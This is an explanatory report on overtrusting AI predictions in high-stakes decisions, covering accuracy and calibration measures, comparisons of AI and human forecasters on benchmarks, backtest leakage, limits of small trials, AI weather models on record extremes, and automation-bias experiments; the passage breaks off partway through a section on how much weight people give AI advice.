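# Overtrust in AI predictions and its long-run consequences for high-stakes decisions

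## What does it mean to overtrust an AI prediction?

Overtrusting an AI prediction means relying on it beyond what testing has shown it to be good for. Such predictions are now common. Lenders use statistical models to estimate who will default, hospitals to estimate which patients are developing a dangerous infection, schools to identify students likely to drop out, and courts to estimate who will fail to appear for trial. Newer systems, built on the large language models behind chatbots, estimate the probabilities of election results, price changes and armed conflicts. Institutions usually cannot check a prediction before acting on it, because the event has not happened yet, so they must decide how much to trust it and may trust it too much or too little.

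A prediction here is a probability or a yes-or-no label for something nobody yet knows, whether in the future (will this borrower default?) or in the present (is this tumour malignant?). A decision is what somebody then does about it. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates steps that people tend to treat as one. A model turns data about a case into a risk score. A person or a rule sorts the scores into categories, such as "high risk" for anything above a cut-off. Somebody then chooses an action for the people in that category, and an outcome follows. The score affects people only through theategory and the action.

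A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does large harm that is hard to reverse. A bank that wrongly refuses a small loan can approve it the next week, but a surgeon who removes a healthy organ cannot put it back. The European Union's AI Act uses reversibility as one criterion for classifying a use of AI as high-risk. Under *Article 7.2(i)*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

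### Relying on more than the tests support

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery, gives the classic account of overtrust. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and defines overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots under the name "overreliance", which refers to behaviour. For example, a judge who doubts a risk score but always follows it to save trouble relies on it completely.

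For decisions inside institutions, it helps to define overtrust as relying on a prediction more than its *tested* reliability for that use justifies. Lee and See measure trust against a system's true capabilities, but an institution never observes those directly. It has only test results, if there are any, and can answer only for what it did with them. One well-known cause of overtrust is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it failed to flag, despite contrary evidence.

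Someone can therefore overtrust a forecast even when it comes true. Suppose a surgeon operates because a model puts the risk of death at 2%, though nobody has tested the model on patients like this one, and the patient lives. The surgeon still overtrusted the model. If the real risk was 20%, four in five such patients would have lived anyway, so this patient's survival is very weak evidence for the 2% estimate. Conversely, if a doctor acts on a thoroughly tested forecast that an outcome is 95% likely and it doesn't happen, the doctor was unlucky but did not overtrust the forecast.

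Much of the experimental research instead defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance. These errors are easy to count in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the answers. But Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that this definition leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes by outcome, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance, so the same people seem to follow the AI both too little and too much. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by judging reliance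 on expected payoff, that is, on what a rational person would have done with the information available at the time. A definition based on tested reliability is consistent with this approach.

### What an institution can leave untested

"Tested" is a slippery word, because a model can pass one kind of test while nobody has tried the others.

The most basic question is whether the model is accurate. Answering it requires ground truth, an independently measured outcome to compare with the prediction. Ground truth can be hard to get. A court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have turned up for trial. For forecasts of world events, someone has to decide what happened, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) cites error rates of 1 to 5% when an automated search makes that decision. Where good outcome data exist, developers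 usually start with internal validation, which means testing the model on data from the same population they built it on.

Whether the model is accurate here and now is a separate question. External validation tests it on people, places or times that played no part in building it. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that do well in internal tests often do worse elsewhere, and Raji and colleagues give a widely used hospital sepsis alarm as an example. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that one validation is never enough because patients and the ways of measuring them differ from place to place and change over time. This is called distribution shift, a change in the world or the data that makes current cases unlike those used to build or test the model. A good result from one hospital in 2022 may therefore not hold at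 another hospital or in a later year. The problem is at least as bad for general-purpose AI, where Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in real use.

Acting on an accurate prediction may not improve outcomes. Raji and colleagues give the example of carrying an umbrella, where a good rain forecast is enough because umbrellas are known to keep off rain. Few interventions work as reliably. Si and colleagues point out that an accurate model of who will develop psychosis might prevent few cases, because effective preventive treatments are scarce. The direct test is to compare outcomes with and without the prediction, but researchers rarely do this. They publish an estimated 10,000 new clinical prediction models a year, yet Si and colleagues call studies of impact "concerningly scarce", even for tools in routine use. *Beyond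 AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, recommends an easier final check after internal and external validation, which is to calculate whether the model's benefits would outweigh its false alarms. This is much better than nothing, but it cannot show whether busy staff will act on the number as intended.

### Measures of accuracy

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard measures to a model that estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data come from an external validation on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, so the base rate (the share of cases in which the event is present) was 49%.

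The model's AUROC was 0.91. This means that, given one randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, the model assigns the higher probability of malignancy to the woman with the malignant tumour 91% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make even the women at greatest risk appear safe, but would not change the AUROC.

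Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the cases with a forecast of 30%, for example, about 30% should turn out positive. The ovarian model ranked the women well, but its calibration was weaker. There were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied, so it understated the women's risk.

Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alarms that are correct. When an alarm was raised at any probability of 10% or more, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had malignant tumours, a positive predictive value of 72%. This figure depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of tumours that are malignant. Suppose the same model were used in a clinic where only 5% of tumours are malignant, and it still flagged the same share of malignant tumours and the same share of benign ones. Among 1,000 women, it would flag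 about 48 with malignant tumours and 339 with benign ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 12%.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The score rewards both calibration and discrimination, which matters because a calibrated forecast can still be useless. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but helps no one. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is worse calibrated but clearly more useful, and has the lower Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

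The Brier score, where lower is better, also has a weakness, because scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate *b* can expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. In a mixed set, the coin flips therefore have the most influence on the average. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips scores 0.125. One with moderate skill on the coin flips and none on the rare events gets a better score, about 0.10, even though the first forecaster is more useful to anyone worried about rare disasters.

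### When 90% means 70%

A forecaster says 90% on each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. The Brier score is

$$\frac{70\,(0.9-1)^2+30\,(0.9-0)^2}{100}=\frac{0.7+24.3}{100}=0.25$$

Saying 70% each time would have scored

$$\frac{70\,(0.7-1)^2+30\,(0.7-0)^2}{100}=\frac{6.3+14.7}{100}=0.21$$

The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point exaggeration. Saying 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, so overconfidence cancelled everything the forecaster gained by knowing that these events were more likely than not. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation over 100 events, though it would be over ten, since a forecaster whose 90% predictions were well calibrated would see seven or fewer of ten come true about 7% of the time.

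Even a difference of 0.04 can turn an expected profit into a loss. Suppose the event being predicted is that a borrower repays a loan. A repaid loan earns the lender €1,000 and a default costs €4,000, so lending breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. A lender who believes the 90% prediction makes all 100 loans and expects a profit of €50,000. But only 70 borrowers repay, earning the lender €70,000, while the other 30 default and cost it €120,000. The lender loses €50,000, which it could have avoided by making no loans.

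In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) use "trusting a prediction" to mean acting as if the stated probability were true. They measure miscalibration by how much payoff a decision-maker who trusts the predictions loses because of it. The loss is zero when forecasts are calibrated, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states the corresponding theorem that taking such forecasts at face value is the best way to use them. When forecasts are miscalibrated, the loss depends on the probability at which the decision breaks even.

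| Cost of one default | Break-even chance of repayment | Profit the lender expects at 90% | Profit the lender gets at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,500 | 60% | €75,000 | €25,000 |
| €4,000 | 80% | €50,000 | −€50,000 |
| €8,000 | 89% | €10,000 | −€170,000 |

When a default costs €1,500, lending is the right decision whether the chance of repayment is 70% or 90%, so the exaggerated forecast only leads the lender to expect too many repayments. More generally, Hu and Wu show that miscalibration does no harm unless the stated probability and the real frequency fall on opposite sides of the decision-maker's threshold. As a default gets more expensive, the threshold rises towards 90% and the damage grows. (Above €9,000, even a lender who believed the 90% forecast would stop lending.) High-stakes decisions tend to have high thresholds like these, because the harm from a failure is many times the gain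 from a success. Van Calster and colleagues warn that miscalibration around the threshold can make using a medical model worse than using none. If the failures are deaths, people who trust the forecast expect 10 in every 100 cases when there will be 30.

### Undertrust, and the alternative

The opposite error is undertrust, which means ignoring or overriding a prediction that is more reliable than the alternative. If the lender for whom a default costs €1,500 discovers that the forecaster exaggerates and stops lending, it loses the €25,000. The sensible response is to read "90%" as 70% and keep lending, which anyone with enough past cases to compare can do.

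How much to trust a model therefore depends on the alternative. A model that is wrong 30% of the time is worth following if the doctor on duty is wrong 40% of the time, but not if the doctor is wrong 10% of the time. Guo and colleagues build this comparison into their framework by using the better of the human alone and the AI alone as their baseline. They look at how often a decision-maker sides with the AI when the two disagree. This lets them separate the loss from siding with the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from siding with it in the wrong cases, which can occur even when a doctor follows the AI as often as she should.

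Undertrust also occurs in practice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of the chances the AI gave them to correct themselves, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Both rates are small, they have different denominators, and they rest on the outcome-based definition. They show that people do ignore good advice, but not which error is more common in a hospital or a ministry, where the tasks differ from those in the experiment.

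Overtrust depends on what testing has shown, while undertrust depends on which source is actually more reliable. Suppose a hospital has an untested model that happens to be better than its doctors. The hospital is overtrusting the model if it relies on it, and undertrusting the model if it ignores it. It cannot find out how much to trust the model until someone scores the model and the doctors on the same patients.

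## How accurate are AI forecasts, and where is their accuracy untested?

World events are one of the few subjects on which researchers regularly compare the accuracy of human and AI forecasts. On questions that resolve within weeks or months, the best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters. But many high-stakes decisions depend on rare disasters, unprecedented events or the distant future, for which there is little or no record of forecasting accuracy.

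### How an AI forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary large language models inside a program, called a scaffold, that takes them through a research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes the system used by one company, Cassi AI. Suppose the question is whether two countries at war will sign a ceasefire by 1 March. The system breaks this into sub-questions, such as whether talks are under way and how often similar wars have ended in a truce, and turns them into search queries. It retrieves documents and filters out any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts from the remaining documents, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives a final probability.

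Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes the instructions it gives its own bots. Before answering a yes-or-no question, the bot has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one scenario that would lead to a no, and one that would lead to a yes. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

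Combining several forecasts protects against a single bad answer. For example, if four runs give 5%, 7%, 8% and 40%, their median is 7.5%. But a mistake that all the models share will still affect the combined forecast, and adding weak forecasters can make the result worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots almost matched a team of human professionals, while a team of all 274 bots did far worse.

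In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% and listed 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A team of expert human forecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. Institutions can therefore get AI forecasts on many questions that nobody would have paid people to study, and most of these forecasts will have no human forecast to be compared with.

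### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test with two types of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from public data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. "Market questions" come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their probabilities. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the example of whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

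The institute converts Brier scores into an index on which a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50 and a perfect forecaster gets 100. Harford reports 68.9 for superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts), 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. The best human and AI forecasters are therefore much better than guesswork but far from perfect. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to each of a list of events, all of which then happened.

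In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest and beat the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute calculated that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16%. The data therefore do not establish a difference in accuracy between these systems and superforecasters, which is a weaker finding than showing that they are equal. The institute also said that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

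The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but says this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, rejects the claim of parity. It has a commercial interest in doing so, but some of its objections are good. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. Randomised research has found that teams do better. ForecastBench therefore compares AI with a weaker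 service than the one Good Judgment's clients would buy. The company also complains that some "market questions", such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, need little judgement about novel events.

Interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve provide only weak evidence that humans forecast better than AI. The Financial Times tested an AI system on past decisions and found it no better or worse than the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its example is the September 2025 rate cut, to which they gave a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. But a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, where 0 is perfect, so the superforecasters could score only slightly better than the market. A 100% forecast also leaves no room for error.

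Superforecasters expected AI to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. AI probably reached parity, which is a lower bar, less than five months after the survey was published. Some respondents argued that an early AI win would mean little, partly because the institute tests so many systems that one will eventually win by luck.

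### How much do the models add to the market price?

On market questions, ForecastBench gives all participants, human and AI, a recent market price. That price is already a forecast, because if a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 36 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 36%. A model can get a respectable score by copying the price, and Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

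Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how common this problem is by comparing 527 entries with the prices in their prompts. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the unchanged price would have. Some entries would beat the price by luck across 527 tests, and after Dominus corrected for this, none did demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, and both significantly beat the price before the correction.

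ForecastBench also tests its own baseline models, which lack the research tools of specialised systems, on market questions with and without the market price. They score 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price they score 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. An institution's own questions rarely have a market price, so a model's score on market questions is a poor basis for choosing it to answer them. The result does not carry over directly to systems that can search. It is also not evidence that humans forecast better, because the superforecasters saw the prices too.

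Dominus also found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed. The score fell because the index depends on the difficulty of a growing pool of questions. An AI system's August score is therefore on a different scale from the superforecasters' April score, and the two can't be compared directly.

### FutureEval

In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same months. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. Typical questions are how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date.

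The head-to-head score is zero when the teams do equally well and negative when the professionals do better. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm of the result, and multiplies by 100. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did (a ratio of 0.82). Wilson gives the scores for every season in which Metaculus made the comparison.

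| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals for four seasons, then almost caught up. The best individual professionals still do well. Nine of the ten professionals outranked every bot in spring 2026, and four of the ten did so in summer.

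These nonsignificant results don't rule out a real difference. In spring, with 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson's p-value for summer (0.935) implies an uncertainty of about plus or minus 6 points, so either team could be meaningfully better. Still, FutureEval uses fresh human forecasts but few questions, while ForecastBench tests the AI systems on far more questions but uses old human forecasts. Because their weaknesses differ, their agreement is decent evidence of rough parity on short-range questions.

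### A clear AI advantage, in simulation

AI has a much larger lead in a study of medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results in October. In the study's simulation, the AI system or a human physician has to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI "physicians" that suggest diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests are worth their cost.

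Park (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that the AI system was right on 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without. On cases drawn from emergency admissions in the United States, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Those generalists may be the wrong comparison. Park reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The choice of cases also matters, because medical journals publish cases whose diagnosis was instructive. A system that readily suggests rare diseases would do well on them but might order many needless tests in an ordinary clinic, though the emergency cases partly answer this worry. Real patients, unlike simulated ones, can also misremember symptoms, refuse a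 biopsy or get worse while waiting for a result.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish whether patients would be better off. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. A lead of more than 30 points is a strong reason to do that study quickly. If even half of that lead holds up in practice, hospitals that ignore the system will miss diagnoses they could have made.

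### Leakage in backtests

Live tests are slow, so developers often use backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before they occurred. Backtests are vulnerable to leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the system. A language model's training data may include accounts of the event, and instructing the model to ignore them is unreliable. A search tool restricted to old pages may still return an article that an editor updated after the event, or one with the wrong date.

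The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a developer in 2026 tests a system only on questions that have already resolved. The test could include "Will this president resign before 2030?" only if the president had already resigned or another event, such as a death in office, had settled the question early. A system that always answered yes to such questions would appear to forecast well.

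The investment firm Bridgewater reported in 2025 that its AIA Forecaster system had a Brier score of 0.108 on resolved ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. It also found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. Even that little leakage could matter when the gap between the scores is only 0.003. Paleka and colleagues treat leakage as one of the main reasons to distrust claims like Bridgewater's.

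In ForecastBench's ordinary rounds, models cannot look up or recall the answers because, as Epoch AI points out, nobody knows the outcomes when the models make their forecasts. But researchers cannot score a forecast until the outcome is known, so quick results cover only short-range forecasts.

### What no failures in 300 trials means

Even an honest live test has trouble with rare failures. Suppose a hospital tries a system on 300 patients and it makes no dangerous mistake. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that the trial has not ruled out at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

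$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

A perfect record in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hospital system that used the model on 100,000 patients a year could have 1,000 dangerous mistakes without contradicting the trial. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures.

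The rule applies equally to small probabilities. Suppose an AI system gives each of 300 different disasters a 0.1% chance, and none happens. If the real chance of each had been 0.5%, five times as high, there would still have been a 22% chance of seeing no disasters. This apparently excellent record is therefore only weak evidence that the real chance was 0.1% rather than 0.5%, a difference that might matter a lot to an insurer or a defence ministry.

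The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that trials are independent and resemble future cases. Three hundred forecasts about a single election night are far from 300 independent trials, since one polling error can bias them all. Forecasts from calm years, however many, do not test accuracy in a crisis.

### Distant and unprecedented events

Forecasts about 2050 can't be checked yet. The closest thing to a test is a tournament on long-term risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate. No one knows yet whether accuracy on near-term questions predicts accuracy on questions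 about 2050.

Without outcomes to check forecasts against, people look at whether forecasters agree. When Alexander asked a second AI company, Preseen, his question about respiratory infections, its system gave 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. This agreement shows that the answer does not depend on one system's quirks, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because forecasters who read the same sources can make the same mistake.

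Unprecedented events are a separate problem, and AI progress is the best-documented example. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, despite their success in geopolitics, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one within months.

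One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and Alexander says some experts doubt that there is a problem. Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. A plausible cause is the habit of giving extra weight to the status quo, which Metaculus builds into its bots' instructions. This habit improves accuracy in most fields in most years but reduces it when a trend is accelerating. Forecasts of what would happen *if* a government adopted some policy are even less proven. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

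A lack of testing is not evidence that a forecast is wrong, but people may be tempted to use it as an excuse to dismiss forecasts they dislike. Alexander asked the two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree to a treaty to slow down AI, which his own movement favors. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside the range where such systems are good, and admitted that this was "a bad look". He may have been right, given how badly forecasters have done on AI, but the alternative to the systems' forecasts may be just as untested.

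### AI weather models and record-breaking extremes

AI models predict everyday weather very well, but a strong everyday record can hide weaknesses. Forecasters can check the models daily by comparing each prediction of temperature, wind and pressure with what happened, all over the world. Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, reported that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physics-based model, began issuing its own AI forecasts alongside it in February 2025.

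In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested GraphCast and other leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind. A physics-based model was more accurate at nearly all lead times. The AI models tended to predict temperatures that were too low on record hot days, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather, which contain no example of a new record. Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, which still hold in record-breaking conditions.

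In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of an AI weather model called FourCastNet. They trained one on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. They tested both on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest category. The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast these storms accurately. Yet on global weather it was about as accurate as the version trained on everything, so a weather service that looked only at average scores could not have told which model would fail in the worst storms.

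When the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, FourCastNet kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. AI models may therefore be able to forecast an event that is new to one place if their training data includes similar events in another. Newer models might do better than FourCastNet, which is an early one, but somebody has to run the same test on them to find out. Forecasters who refused to use AI on ordinary days would lose accuracy and gain nothing. The obvious answer is to run both types of model side by side, but this works only as long as somebody maintains the physics-based one.

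### Is there a ceiling on forecasting skill?

Some of the future is unpredictable for everyone, so there is a limit to how good even an ideal forecaster's Brier score can be. There is disagreement about how close trained human forecasters already are to this limit in geopolitics.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think trained human forecasters are already very close to the limit of possible accuracy. They argue that AI far surpassed humans at chess because human limitations matter a lot there, whereas most of the remaining error in forecasting comes from chance. They therefore predict, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. An older doubt, found in *Human and Algorithmic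 Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, is that geopolitics is poorly suited to algorithms because its data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. Language models that read news reports have largely overcome that obstacle. This progress doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which allows for AI matching trained humans and rules out only a meaningful lead.

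Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things but says he has found no decisive refutation of this argument. He treats it as an experiment. Forecasting bots have been improving steadily, and if the trend continues, they should be well ahead of the best people by mid-2027. If they instead level off at about the standard of the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right, perhaps about other skills too. He expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one within two. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he expects no miracles but thinks further gains of ordinary size are possible.

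de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a reason to expect such gains. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the matter, but he had argued the opposite a year earlier. He now thinks that people often use judgement as a substitute for research they have no time to do. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, for example. The AI systems also still have mundane faults, such as failing to open some web pages, and fixing these should make them more accurate.

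The results so far fit both views. The bots' score against the professionals rose from −20.03 to −1.25 and then to −0.26, and the last gain is far too small to tell whether the bots have plateaued or are still improving. How long it will take to settle the question depends on the size of any lead the bots gain. In spring 2026, 99 questions gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 tournaments of the same size. That would take more than four years at three tournaments a year. One or two tournaments would be enough to detect a 10-point lead, so Alexander's timetable is reasonable if the lead is that large. It is much too short to detect a 2-point lead, and the two sides would also have to agree on whether 2 points is "meaningful".

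A fair test would use live geopolitical questions, since a lead in predicting share prices would not count against Narayanan and Kapoor. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already provides a useful record. It lists probabilities from experts and the Metaculus community alongside those of three AI companies, and tracks the questions as they resolve. But it is getting harder to define a human forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed their forecasters simple automated tools, and de Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If people match AI only by consulting it, both sides of the debate could say the result supports them.

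## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Checking a prediction takes time and usually finds no error. The more accurate a system becomes, the less a check is worth, so people often have good reason to stop. But once they stop, they are unlikely to notice if the system gets worse.

### Acting on wrong advice, and missing what the system missed

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the system failed to flag (an error of omission). A doctor might prescribe a drug because the software recommends it, even though the patient's notes list an allergy to it. A nurse might not check on a deteriorating patient because no alarm has sounded.

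*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep an aircraft on target and pressed the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the computer was sometimes wrong but the map and gauges never were. Of the 100 events, the computer failed to announce six, and on another six it gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments.

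The students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while those without it missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the instruments showed that each was wrong. Overrating the computer does not explain these errors, because the students guessed that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

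Even so, the students with the computer did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the computer was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If each mistake on those 12 events had done twice as much harm as a mistake on the others, the students would have been better off without the computer. An institution that counts only total errors could therefore adopt a system that makes its most harmful errors more common.

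In a second experiment on the same simulator, Skitka gave some students a co-pilot to help watch the instruments. This made no significant difference to either kind of error.

Errors of omission are harder to study because an experiment that always shows a recommendation cannot detect them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point and the general public, had this limitation.

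### How much weight people give AI advice

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. They cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

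*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learn from experience which systems deserve their trust only if somebody tells them the right answers. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI adviser that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept the advice of a consistently accurate adviser 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the accurate adviser and 48% for the wrong one. The exact percentages may not carry over to most prediction systems, which don't try to persuade, but many institutions also work without prompt feedback.

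In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a city manager who makes an estimate, sees advice and then makes a final forecast. When participants saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first estimate only about a third of the weight in the final forecast. Someone who started at 100 while both systems recommended 130 would typically have finished near 120.

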